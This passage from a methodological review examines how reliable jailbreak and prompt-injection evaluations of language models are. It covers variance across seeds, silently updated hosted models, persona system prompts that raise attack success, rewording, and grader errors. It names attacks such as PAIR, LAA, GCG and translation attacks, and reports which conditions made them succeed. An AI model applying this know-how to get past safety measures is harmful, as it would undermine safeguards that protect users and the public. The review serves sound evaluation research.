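Bhatt, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *Large Empirical Case Study*, reran such a search against GPT-4o-mini acting as an agent with access to files, email and the web. The attacks were indirect prompt injections, not jailbreaks, but the same question of repeatability applies. They ran two versions of the search with five seeds each. The versions differed in how the program checked whether a situation was new. The number of findings per run ranged from 0 to 16. One version averaged 1.8 findings with a standard deviation of 1.3, and the other averaged 4.6 with a standard deviation of 6.0.

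One of the second version's five seeds produced 16 findings, and running only that seed would have made this version look far better than the first. The other four seeds produced seven findings in total, an average of 1.75, which is practically the same as the first version's. Bhatt and colleagues rightly conclude that single-seed comparisons are unreliable, but several of their own experiments used only the seed that produced 16. For instance, they report that adding a reward for promising steps cut the findings from 16 to 1, and infer that such rewards do harm. But 16 was the outlier, and 1 is not far below what the other seeds found without the reward.

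A "finding" here is also only an automatic alert. Bhatt and colleagues report that 70% to 90% of the alerts in their experiments were false positives, so some of the variation between runs comes from false alarms.

A search may repeat less well than a fixed list because each prompt depends on what has happened so far. A lucky early success can lead the program to many similar successes, while an unlucky refusal can lead it to prompts that rarely work. Two runs may therefore differ in the prompts they try as well as in the responses they get. With a fixed list, luck on one request does not affect the next, so good and bad luck tend to average out. If a search's findings arrived independently, the standard deviation between runs would be roughly the square root of the mean, or about 2.1 for a mean of 4.6. The observed 6.0 is nearly three times that, as one would expect if findings came in clusters.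 However, the other version's standard deviation of 1.3 is almost exactly the square root of its mean, and five runs are too few to establish whether findings cluster.

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) separates noise in the attack search from noise in the grader. It reports three runs of the same search, with different seeds, against one undefended model, and compares which harmful behaviours each run elicited. The measure of agreement is the phi coefficient, a correlation for yes-or-no data that equals 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. Pairs of runs agreed at 0.62 on average, while the grader agreed with itself at 0.93 when it marked the same responses twice, so most of the disagreement between runs came from the search. This result again concerns individual requests, and the overall success rate may have varied much less.

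Some automated attacks give similar results when repeated. *SALSA* (2026) reports an average success rate of 98.6%, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points, for an attack run on Llama 2 13B Chat with five seeds and up to 100 attempts per request. But all five runs used the same trained attack generator, so the standard deviation leaves out any variation from training. A rate so close to 100% also has little room to vary. For 100 requests, the binomial standard error at that rate is 1.2 points.

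More moderate rates are less steady, at least in small tests. *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) uses a language model as a manipulative attacker that improvises its side of the conversation. Three identical reruns under each of six conditions gave standard deviations from 0 to 11.5 points, with an average of 7.1. The published averages and deviations suggest that each condition had only about six or ten tasks, so a single changed outcome would move the rate by 10 to 17 points. The paper argues that totals across the full set of 320 tasks per model are stable, which is statistically plausible, but the reruns covered only a subset of those tasks.

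### Retesting a hosted model months later

Larsen and Zahran's team ran open-weight models under their own control, so they knew the model was the same in every run. Most leading commercial models run only on a company's servers. If the success rate of one of these models changes between March and September, the test may be unreliable, or the company may have changed the system, in which case both results could be right.

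*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined what nine AI developers disclose about such changes. All nine offered model names with a date or version number, but only five documented a name that stays tied to one fixed version. Developers often reuse a general name for successive versions. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases over nineteen months. Only Anthropic's safety evaluation named a specific version that outsiders can call, and no developer gave outsiders a way to confirm that the system they reach is the one in the published evaluation. One person scored the developers using public documents and ordinary access, so the study measures disclosure, not how often systems change.

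Even when the model version stays the same, the deployed system can change, because companies can alter filters and system prompts without renaming the model. The same model can also have different filters on different services. According to Abraham and Bucknall, Microsoft's Azure applies a default content filter to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own service does not. Companies also withdraw old versions. Anthropic removed Claude 3 Haiku from its own service in April 2026, although Amazon listed it until September. Six of the nine developers also have terms of use that restrict benchmarking or could discourage it.

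Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, looked for changes in 189 hosted models by sending each one the letter "x" every hour for more than four months. They recorded the probabilities that each model assigned to its possible first words, which normally fluctuate around a steady average, and looked for sudden shifts. They found 37 suspected changes, a little under one per model per year of monitoring. All but three were in open-weight models hosted by various companies, and none were in the 19 OpenAI models they tracked.

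This method is sensitive enough to detect a single step of extra training, so a change it detects may not affect refusals. It can also miss changes that matter for jailbreaks, since a harmless "x" would not trigger a new filter on harmful requests. The researchers had no independent record of real changes to check their results against. They asked four of the companies about suspected changes. Two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of them, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

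Hardly any published studies from 2025 or 2026 appear to repeat the same jailbreak test on the same named model weeks or months later. A well-known 2023 study by Chen and colleagues found large changes in the behaviour of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over several months, but as Chauvin and colleagues point out, it compared versions that were openly different. The nearest recent case is *For Research Purpose Only* (2026), which tested an attack in May 2026 and later followed up on GPT-5.6 Sol. The attack was much less effective the second time, but this was a newer model. The provider's filters also blocked the long prompts of two comparison attacks before the model could respond, so those results don't show how the model itself would have behaved.

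Cost is part of the reason these tests are rarely repeated. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) notes that full evaluations are usually too expensive to repeat across many models. One project that ran a general benchmark on five models four times a day stopped after 40 days because, according to Chauvin and colleagues, it cost $5 a day. That is very little money for AI research, so a lack of interest in replication probably plays a part too. Without more repeat tests, nobody can currently say with much confidence how well a published jailbreak score for a commercial model holds up after six months.

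### Forecasting failures that a small test misses

Small tests are especially likely to miss rare successes. If 400 independent attempts produce no success, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.75% (at 95% confidence), or about 7,500 successes in a million attempts. Researchers have tried to forecast rare successes from small samples, either for more attempts at the same requests or for a larger number of different requests.

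Feng and colleagues fit a beta distribution to the requests' success probabilities to forecast results at 1,000 attempts per request from results at 100. The forecasts were off by 1.7 points on average and by about six at worst. They were too low in nine of the 12 combinations of attack, model and grader, and too high in only two, so developers should perhaps assume that the method slightly underestimates attack success. It still worked fairly well with only 40 of the 159 requests, when the average error rose to 2.9 points. But those 40 came from the same benchmark as the rest, so this does not test whether the forecast carries over to other kinds of request.

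Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, take on the harder problem of different requests. They want to predict, from a few hundred or a thousand prompts, the most dangerous prompt among tens of thousands. For each prompt in the small sample, they estimate the probability $p$ of a harmful output, which may be tiny even if the model has never actually produced one. They then convert it to a score:

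$$\psi=-\log(-\log p)$$

Extreme value theory suggests that the highest score in a set of $n$ prompts should rise roughly linearly with $\log n$. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores in the small sample and extend it to larger $n$.

The tests used Claude models and prompts seeking information about dangerous chemical and biological substances. They forecast results for sets of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts from samples of 100 to 1,000. The forecast for the worst prompt was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method assuming a log-normal distribution had an average error of 2.4 on the same scale, and its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. In most of these tests, "harmful output" meant one specific sentence, whose probability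 takes little compute to calculate. A smaller experiment sampled Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers and searched them for a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

An error of a factor of 50 is not comparable to an error of 1.7 percentage points. Feng and colleagues forecast rates that were mostly above 70%, while Jones and colleagues forecast probabilities that were often tiny. In absolute terms, the errors of Jones's group averaged under two percentage points. If a single success matters, it would still be useful to know whether the risk is nearer one in a thousand or one in a million.

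Both methods assume that future prompts will resemble the sample. Jones and colleagues drew their small and large sets from the same source, and acknowledge that real attackers may adapt their prompts to the model. Better samples are hard to find. *SCARCE* (2026), another attempt to estimate rare jailbreaks, started from public collections such as JailbreakBench, which has only about 200 distinct behaviours. *SCARCE* expanded its data to around 2,000 by adding variants, but still considers it too limited to model the range of people who use a deployed system.

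## Experiments that change the wording or the system prompt

In real use, prompts vary in ways that rerunning a test doesn't capture. App developers tell the same model, in the system prompt, to act as a tutor, a translator or a sales assistant, and two people who want the same harmful information will seldom ask for it in the same words. If these differences change a success rate much more than a rerun does, the rate measured with one prompt is a poor predictor of the rate with another.

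### The same attack under another system prompt

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, tested seven open-weight models of 7 to 13 billion parameters: two Llama 2 models, Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. They ran three published attacks (PAIR, LAA and AutoDAN) on each model in its default state, using 50 requests from the AdvBench list, and saved the resulting prompts. They then sent each model its own saved prompts again, unchanged, under five other system prompts at temperature 0. Each system prompt gave the model a personality high in one of the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness or neuroticism.

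Under the conscientious persona, LAA's success rate against Llama 2 7B rose from 2% to 58%, even though that persona's prompt tells the model to be cautious. Under the agreeable persona, AutoDAN's success rate against Llama 3.1 8B fell from 54% to 2%. Park and colleagues say they did not design their prompts to affect safety, but the agreeable one tells the model to be a "moral compass", so this fall is less surprising than the rise. With no attack, the success rate was 0% in every state.

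In 18 of the 21 model-attack pairs, at least one of the five personas gave a higher success rate than the default. This is weak evidence that personas matter, because chance alone would produce a similar count. If the five personas and the default were interchangeable, a persona would have the highest rate five times in six, or in about 17.5 of 21 pairs (ignoring ties). In nine of the 18 pairs, the rise was four points or less, which is one or two requests out of 50. The rise exceeded 12 points in only three pairs, all involving Llama 2 models. Averaged over all 21 pairs, the personas raised the success rate by less than half a point. So they did not make models less safe in general, but they changed the success rate substantially in a few pairs, raising it in some and lowering it in others.

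The largest rise also appeared on the full AdvBench list of 520 requests, where the rate went from 1.5% in the default state to 53.9% under the conscientious persona. But on two other lists, with a keyword grader, LAA's success rate against Llama 2 7B was 0% in all six states. The effect of the persona therefore depended on the requests as well as on the model and the attack.

Park and colleagues also tried 15 role prompts that users had shared online, such as "English Tutor". On Llama 2 13B, LAA's default success rate was 14%, and the role prompts' effects ranged from a 10-point drop (a performance engineer) to a 50-point rise (a philosophy tutor). On Llama 2 7B, all 15 raised the success rate, to between 10% and 86%. The five personas had also raised it, so the default state's 2% was the lowest of 21 results. The 2% looks more like a peculiarity of the default state than general resistance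 to LAA.

The ranking of models was more stable when their success rates were far apart. LAA succeeded less often on Llama 2 7B than on Llama 2 13B in the default state (2% against 14%), but much more often under the conscientious persona (58% against 14%). Both models still had lower success rates than the other five in all six states.

The effects were also fairly regular within one model and attack. For Llama 2 13B under LAA, the researchers had GPT-4o write ten paraphrases of each persona. The order of the five personas stayed the same, from openness (an average of 47%) down to agreeableness (18%). But paraphrases of the extraverted persona gave rates from 26% to 48%, against 18% for the original. Of all 50 paraphrases, 46 gave a higher rate than their original and one gave a lower rate.

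The model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while reading a prompt, may partly explain the differences in success rate. Earlier research had linked refusal to a direction in these activations. Park and colleagues trained a simple classifier to find a direction that separates successful from failed attacks, using the activations just before the model starts to answer. A state's average position along this direction correlated strongly with its success rate (r = 0.94). This correlation is partly a result of the method, since the researchers fitted the direction to successes and failures from the same six states. When they applied it to the 15 role prompts, the correlation fell to 0.61. They do not claim that the direction causes the differences.

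The study is also limited to seven small models from 2024 or earlier. GPT-4 alone graded the main results, though it matched the majority of three human annotators on 92 of 100 responses. The attacks were tuned to the default state, so a fall in success rate under a persona might disappear if the attacker retuned them with the persona in place. Park and colleagues checked this for LAA, and retuning changed no rate by more than 12 points. They did not report the same check for AutoDAN, the attack used when the rate fell from 54% to 2%.

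### Newer models and plain requests

Personas had more consistent effects in *Persona Non Grata* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which used plain harmful requests with no attack. Li and colleagues gave 25 personas, including careless and manipulative ones, to four models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. The most dangerous personas were largely the same across models, with rank correlations between 0.71 and 0.96. A persona low in conscientiousness raised Llama 3.1 8B's rate from 3.3% with no persona to 41%. The contrast with Park's results suggests that a persona's effect depends on the attack text, although the two studies also used different personas, requests and graders. Persona effects may also fade over long conversations. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) found that models with personas were at first more likely to answer harmful requests but drifted back towards their usual behaviour.

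A system prompt can change a success rate in two ways. It can make the model worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or it can make the model less inclined to refuse anything. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separated the two with signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for tasks such as hearing a faint tone. If $H$ is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and $F$ is the share of harmless ones that it refuses, then

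$$d'=z(H)-z(F)\qquad\qquad c=-\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H)+z(F)]$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. A higher $d'$ means that the model separates the two kinds of request better. A lower $c$ means that it refuses more of both.

They tested 13 models under eight kinds of system prompt, again without attacks. Models differed greatly in $d'$, while the system prompt mainly changed $c$. On average, $c$ was 0.30 under prompts that stressed refusing and 0.55 under prompts that stressed answering. For a model with the average $d'$ of about 2.4, this increase in $c$ would raise the share of harmful requests it does not refuse from about 19% to 26%, and lower the share of harmless requests it refuses from about 7% to 4%. An attack success rate counts only harmful requests, so the model would appear less robust even though it distinguishes harmful from harmless requests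 as well as before.

This result is some evidence that a model can have a stable property even when the success rate changes. It covers recent systems, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. However, the three proprietary models each answered only 28 to 30 requests, and using different requests for different models can create differences in $d'$. The result may not extend to jailbreaks, which often work by making a harmful request look harmless.

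### Details that papers leave out

Testers also make choices they may not think of as changing the prompt. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, ran the GCG attack against Llama 3.1 8B on 100 requests from *HarmBench* under six set-ups that a careful researcher might use. The set-ups differed in the chat template (the formatting that marks where each speaker's turn begins), the model's numerical precision, the filter on what text the attack may contain, and whether they included a system message.

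The success rate ranged from 71% to 85% with a system message but was 47% without one, so leaving out the system message made the model look much safer. GCG's search is partly random, so some of the 14-point range may be variation between runs, but that is unlikely to explain the drop to 47%.

Some of these differences come from errors in the tester's code. In a test on Llama 2 7B, the success rate was 91% when the attack software accounted for an invisible space at the start of the model's replies and 63% when it mistakenly did not. A reader could not detect this error from the published percentage.

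### Rewording the request

Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, reworded 370 harmful base requests. They prepared four variants of each: a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of Chinese and English, and an indirect or hypothetical version. Five models answered all the versions at temperature 0, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the responses. The means below are calculated from their published rates.

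| Harmful compliance | Original wording | Mean of five wordings | Worst single wording | Any of five wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 5.8% | 7.0% | 12.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6% | 8.8% | 13.5% | 16.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% | 10.2% | 14.9% | 27.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 13.9% | 15.1% | 20.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 25.1% |

Rewording did not make the models less safe on average. Of 20 comparisons between a variant and the original, six were statistically significant after correction, and only one of those showed an increase in the success rate. But different wordings worked for different requests, so the share of requests that succeeded under at least one wording was well above the rate for any single wording. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the third-lowest mean success rate but the highest share of requests that succeeded under at least one of the five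 wordings.

More wordings also mean more attempts, so Zhou and colleagues checked whether repetition alone could explain the gap. They sent the original wording five times to two of the models, and no request changed from safe to unsafe. They did not run this check on Gemini 2.5 Pro, where the gap was largest. Some variants may also no longer have asked for the same thing. The grader judged that 92% to 94% of the first three kinds kept the original intent, but only 82% of the indirect ones. Leaving out the doubtful variants lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's any-of-five rate slightly, from 27.8% to 25.9%. Rewording also made the models refuse 6% to 18% of harmless requests they had previously answered, so the instability may not be specific to safety.

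*How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) tested requests in 44 languages and found that paraphrases succeeded slightly more often than the main translation against every model. The success rate rose from 9.3% to 11.2% for Olmo 3.1 32B and from 0.2% to 0.3% for Qwen 3.5 27B. Results for AI agents vary more. *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (2026) reports that removing threatening words from an attack, while keeping the threat itself, sharply raised the success rate on one benchmark, but rewording had only a small effect on another.

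### Changing an attack's settings

Attacks have adjustable settings too, and papers often report only one combination. Maple and colleagues, whose three-template test of PAIR on Mistral 7B came up earlier, propose two extra figures. Union coverage is the share of requests that succeed under at least one tested configuration. The variant sensitivity measure is

$$\mathrm{VSM}=\frac{\text{best rate}-\text{mean rate}}{\text{best rate}}$$

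which is 0 if every configuration does equally well and approaches 1 if only a few work. They tested nine configurations of PAIR on two models and 36 configurations of an attack called bijection learning on three, using 100 *HarmBench* requests.

| Attack and model | Best configuration | Mean | VSM | Union coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral 7B | 69% | 39.7% | 0.43 | at least 88% |
| Bijection learning, Mistral 7B | 81% | 15.9% | 0.80 | 100% |
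| Bijection learning, Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | 2.7% | 0.84 | 43% |

A reader who saw only the 17% figure for Llama 3.1 8B would not know that typical settings hardly work, or that an attacker who tried all 36 settings would succeed on 43% of requests.

Both measures depend on which configurations the tester includes. Many of the 36 configurations never worked on Llama 3.1 8B, and adding more like them would raise VSM without changing the model or the attacker. Union coverage cannot fall as the tester adds configurations, and it mixes the benefit of variety with that of extra attempts. Three independent runs of a template that succeeds 69% of the time could reach as much as 97%, so the 88% from three different templates does not show that variety helped. Maple and colleagues would need to run the best template three times to find out.

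### When rewording is noise and when it is the attack

Averaging results over different phrasings of a request can hide what a red-team tester wants to know, because the attack consists of finding a phrasing that works. An attacker who tries twenty phrasings and gets working malware from one of them has succeeded, despite the nineteen refusals. In an exam, by contrast, two phrasings of the same question are parallel forms, and if a student answers only one correctly, the examiner treats the difference as noise and averages it out.

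Suppose a tester sends 100 requests to three imaginary models, using four wordings of each:

| | Successful requests | Mean | Worst single wording | Any of four | Range across wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | The same 10 under every wording | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0 points |
| Model Y | A different 10 under each wording | 10% | 10% | 40% | 0 points |
| Model Z | 40 under one wording, none under the others | 10% | 40% | 40% | 40 points |

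The right summary depends on who chooses the wording and what they know. The mean suits users who ask once, in whatever words occur to them, and by that measure the three models are equal. The worst single wording suits an attacker who publishes one template for others to copy, and by that measure Z is the most dangerous. The any-of-four rate suits an attacker who keeps rewording each request until something works, and by that measure Y is as weak as Z. The range shows how far a result for one wording might mislead someone who uses another. It doesn't distinguish X from Y, because Y fails on different requests when the wording changes but its total stays the same.

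*State of What Art?* (2024), a study of ordinary language tasks, draws a similar distinction. It recommends the average score across wordings for developers reporting how well a model copes with rewording, and the highest score for someone building one application, who can pick the best instruction for it. An attacker can also pick the best instruction. The study advises checking the chosen instruction on fresh examples, because the highest of several noisy scores is usually partly luck. The same applies to a tester who reports the most successful of several jailbreak templates.

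A worst-case result also depends on how many wordings are tried. In *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (2024), which measured general performance, Llama 2 70B's average score was 29.2 with one paraphrase per query and 9.4 when only the lowest score from eleven paraphrases was counted. A worst-case jailbreak rate should therefore be reported with the number of wordings, just as an any-of-K rate should be reported with K. The mean depends on how common each wording is in practice, and neither Park's five personas nor Zhou's five wordings are a sample of what people actually use, as both groups acknowledge.

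Measures of spread can mislead people who read them as safety scores. Park and colleagues propose an indicator equal to 1 minus twice the standard deviation of the success rate across states, so 1 means perfect stability. Under LAA, Vicuna scores 0.977 because the attack almost always works, whatever the system prompt. Llama 3.1 8B scores only 0.621, even though every persona made it safer than its default. The indicator is therefore useful only alongside the success rate, which is how Park and colleagues intend it to be used.

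### A valid score for one configuration

A developer could reply that none of this makes a single score wrong. If a test used one system prompt, one wording and one attack setting, its result is a valid estimate for that configuration, just as a measurement of steel's strength is valid for the temperature at which it was taken. Maple and colleagues concede much of this, calling single-configuration scores incomplete rather than incorrect.

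The reply is sound, but only if the developer states the configuration completely. Beyer and colleagues found large effects from formatting and system messages, which papers often don't describe clearly. The result is also more useful if someone actually uses that configuration. A company with one chatbot can test the exact system prompt it ships, and other prompts matter little unless users can change that one. A company that sells access to a model can't do this for every customer, because thousands of app developers will write their own prompts. The default state is then one configuration among many. The developer of a creative writing coach could have inferred almost nothing from the 2% for Llama 2 7B about the 86% that LAA achieved under that role.

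## Audits of graders against human labels

Even when a developer fully describes a test's configuration, a grader still has to decide which responses count as successes. Graders make mistakes, and if a grader makes more of them on one model's answers than on another's, two equally vulnerable models can get different scores. Researchers measure these mistakes by comparing the grader's decisions with human labels on a sample of responses.

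### How graders decide

The simplest grader is a keyword rule, which searches a response for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot" and records a success if it finds none. The rule takes almost no compute and always gives the same text the same mark, but it detects only refusals that use a listed phrase.

A trained classifier is a model tuned on labelled examples specifically to grade responses. For instance, the classifier that Mazeika and colleagues built for *HarmBench* reads a description of a harmful behaviour and a response, then outputs yes or no. Such classifiers may do badly on responses that differ from their training examples.

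Many testers instead prompt a general-purpose language model to grade responses. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compares two common versions. The JailbreakBench grader gives a single overall verdict. The JailbreakRadar grader records a success only if the response adds something beyond repeating the prompt, offers at least some of the requested information or a willingness to give it, and stays on topic.

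With a scored rubric, the grading model rates separate qualities of the response and a formula combines the ratings. The best-known rubric is StrongREJECT, described below. Other graders break the task into smaller steps. JADES splits the harmful request into weighted sub-questions, finds the sentences that bear on each one, scores them on a five-level scale and adds up the weighted scores. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a grader that first extracts the parts of a response that bear on the original request and then judges only those. It makes about ten language model calls per response.

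### Empty jailbreaks

An earlier study reported that translating requests into Scots Gaelic jailbroke GPT-4 43% of the time. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce this and found that the full responses were mostly vacuous or incoherent. They found the same with several other jailbreaks, and concluded that many published success rates were too high because graders checked only whether the model had refused.

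Their own grader also scores how useful the answer is:

$$\text{score}=(1-\text{refused})\times\frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}$$

Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. The grading model rates the response from 1 to 5 on how specific and how convincing it is, and the software rescales both ratings to run from 0 to 1. A refusal therefore scores 0, and so does a response that doesn't refuse but has no content.

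Souly and colleagues tested nine graders on 1,361 responses from four models and 17 jailbreaks. Five hired labellers rated the responses, and the researchers treated the median rating as the correct score. On a scale from 0 to 1, the keyword rule scored responses 0.48 too high on average. The *HarmBench* classifier and the StrongREJECT rubric scored them about 0.01 too high, and OpenAI's moderation filter scored them 0.16 too low.

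The keyword rule also ranked the jailbreaks badly. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, its ranking had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, so jailbreaks it rated higher tended to be ones people rated lower. The rubric's correlation was 0.85.

Souly and colleagues traced part of the problem to the jailbreaks themselves, which can make a model less competent as well as less likely to refuse. They applied 37 jailbreaks to Dolphin, a model trained to answer harmful requests even without a jailbreak. They also tested the jailbreaks on GPT-4o with harmless exam questions. In both cases, the jailbreaks best at preventing refusals tended to produce the worst answers.

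A developer who wants to know whether safety training works could reasonably prefer the *HarmBench* criterion, a clear attempt to comply, while one who worries about actual damage may prefer StrongREJECT's criterion, usefulness.

### What grader errors do to a score

Suppose that a fraction $a$ of a model's responses are real successes. The grader's true positive rate, TPR, is the share of real successes that it marks as successes. Its false positive rate, FPR, is the share of failures that it marks as successes. Real successes then add $\text{TPR}\times a$ to the score, and failures add $\text{FPR}\times(1-a)$, so that

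$$\text{expected score}=\text{TPR}\times a+\text{FPR}\times(1-a)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues apply this to two systems that both have a true rate of 50%. The grader is 80% accurate on both but makes different kinds of mistakes on each. The last two columns repeat the calculation for a true rate of 2%, which is closer to what a developer hopes to see in a well-defended model.

| | TPR | FPR | Score if $a$ = 50% | Accuracy if $a$ = 50% | Score if $a$ = 2% | Accuracy if $a$ = 2% |
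|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 76% | 16% | 46% | 80% | 17% | 84% |
| System B | 90% | 30% | 60% | 80% | 31% | 70% |

System B looks 14 points worse than System A in both cases, although they are equally vulnerable. At a true rate of 2%, the scores are almost all false positives, with real successes contributing only 1.5 of System A's 17 points. The accuracy figures also change with $a$, so a published accuracy doesn't apply to a test with a different share of successes.

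If the grader had the same TPR and FPR for every model, the score would rise linearly with $a$, as long as TPR exceeds FPR. Models would keep their true order, apart from chance, but the gaps between them would shrink. With either row of error rates in the table, a true difference of 10 points would appear as 6. The expected order can be wrong only if the error rates differ between models. For example, a model with a true rate of 2% and System B's error rates would score 31%, while a model with a true rate of 10% and System A's error rates would score 22%.

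Chouldechova and colleagues collect several signs that graders' error rates differ. An earlier study found that a keyword rule and a GPT-4 grader both often marked Claude 2.1's distinctive safe responses as harmful, but seldom made this mistake with other models. Research has also found that language models tend to favour their own output when grading. Error rates may differ between attacks too, because attacks that add strings of nonsense to a prompt may produce garbled answers that some graders count as successes. One team had to filter out responses containing only an end-of-text marker because its classifier flagged them.

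A tester who knows the error rates can solve the equation for the true rate:

$$a=\frac{\text{score}-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}$$

Epidemiologists use the same correction for imperfect medical tests. It requires human labels for responses like those in the test, including both real successes and real failures, preferably for each model and attack separately. TPR has to be clearly higher than FPR because the formula divides by their difference, and dividing by a small number magnifies every error. The formula applies to single responses, not to any-of-K rates.

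The correction is least reliable when the true rate is low. Suppose a tester estimates System A's 16% FPR from 200 labelled failures. The standard error is 2.6 points, which becomes about 4 points in the corrected rate, so the tester could not distinguish a true rate of 2% from zero. Reducing the corrected rate's standard error to half a point would take roughly 14,000 labelled failures. People could reach the same precision without a grader by labelling about 800 randomly chosen responses. The correction is therefore worthwhile only if the grader is much better than this one, or if the same error rates apply to many later tests.

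In any-of-K tests, as mentioned earlier, false positives also accumulate. For a model that never really complies, and with independent grader errors, the share of requests that appear broken is $1-(1-\text{FPR})^K$:

| FPR | 1 response | 10 responses | 100 responses | 1,000 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | 100% |
| 4% | 4% | 34% | 98% | 100% |
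| 16% | 16% | 83% | 100% | 100% |

In practice the errors are probably not independent. A model often gives similar responses to the same request, and a grader that misreads one is likely to misread the others, so false successes should cluster on some requests. That would make the real figures lower than those in the table. But an attack that uses a grader's marks to guide its search may exploit the grader's mistakes, which would raise the figures.

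### Changing the grader but not the attack

Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks against Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B, using 50 requests. They graded the results with a keyword rule, a trained classifier from an earlier jailbreak study, and a Qwen3 30B model following the StrongREJECT rubric.

The graders disagreed most about an attack that translates requests into Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Zulu and Guarani. Over the 150 combinations of request and model, the keyword rule counted 144 successes (96.0%), the classifier 94 (62.7%), and the rubric four (2.7%). The attack ranked first of eight under the first two graders and last under the third. The researchers read the 50 Vicuna responses that the classifier's selection step had picked out and found that 31 just translated the request back into English, without refusing or answering it.

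However, the rubric was more lenient than the classifier on DeepInception, an attack that wraps the request in layers of fiction. The attack had no successes under the classifier but 56 out of 150 (37.3%) under the rubric.

The order of the models was more stable than the order of the attacks. Averaging the published rates over the eight attacks gives:

| Grader | Llama 2 7B | Qwen3 8B | Vicuna 7B |
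|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword rule | 44.8% | 73.5% | 86.8% |
| Trained classifier | 14.8% | 17.8% | 27.5% |
| StrongREJECT rubric | 10.0% | 23.3% | 47.3% |

Every grader ranks Llama 2 safest and Vicuna least safe, as the fixed-trait reading predicts. But the comparison covers only three models, and the gaps between them are mostly wide.

The comparison has other weaknesses. Part of the disagreement comes from how each procedure chose a response, because some attacks produced several responses to a request and the three graders did not always judge the same one. Nobody checked the Qwen3 grader against a full set of human labels. The same model helped write the prompts for one attack, which scored 100% against Vicuna under the rubric.

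The team used some of the same graders in its other two experiments, described earlier. The rubric graded both versions of the attempt-budget test on Vicuna, so an attack ranking can reverse even when the grader stays the same. The success rate of DeepInception, the attack that gained, rose from 32% to 66% with five responses per request instead of one. Some of that gain may be false, because the grader could wrongly count any of the four extra responses as a success.

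In the experiment that repeated 50 unmodified requests 100 times each, the rubric counted 25 requests as broken, while the informal check by hand counted about 21. Some of the responses were incoherent text containing words from the request. Even a fairly accurate grader could produce the four extra requests. If the 21 requests are all among the 25, and the rubric graded all 100 responses to each request, it would be enough for the rubric to count about 0.15% of failed responses as successes.

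In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison for Garak, a popular open-source program that scans models for vulnerabilities. About 82% of Garak's built-in graders are fixed rules. The researchers ran 25 categories of attack on three models and collected about 23,000 responses. They graded each response with both Garak's default grader and the language model Grok 4.1.

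Erez and colleagues call a category unstable if the two graders disagreed on more than 5% of its responses, and 22 of the 25 categories were unstable. That threshold is low, but the graders disagreed on more than half of the responses in six categories. The disagreement rate ranged from 1.3% in a category called "Continuation" to 97% in one called "Misleading".

The researchers used a third language model, GPT-5.2, as a reference to estimate which grader was right. In the unstable categories, Grok's labels matched the reference 89% of the time and those of Garak's default graders matched it 72% of the time, although the default graders did better in four categories. In the "Misleading" category, the default grader matched the reference on only 2% of responses. Random guessing would match far more often, so this grader probably has a faulty rule or uses a different definition of success.

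Erez and colleagues also report that scores can vary by up to 33 points in either direction depending on the grader. That figure is an upper limit, and they did not observe any score moving that far. For each category, they took the share of responses on which Grok and GPT-5.2 disagreed, then added it to and subtracted it from the score. A score would move by the full amount only if every disagreement went the same way, and it would not move at all if half went each way.

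The reference grader, GPT-5.2, is also a language model and may make some of the same mistakes as Grok. One of the researchers labelled 200 responses by hand and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93% of them. In ten of the 14 disagreements, GPT-5.2 graded the response a success and the researcher did not.

### Accurate graders and coin flips

Comparing graders with each other shows that the choice of grader matters, but determining which one is more accurate requires human labels. Two 2026 audits used human labels and reached seemingly opposite conclusions.

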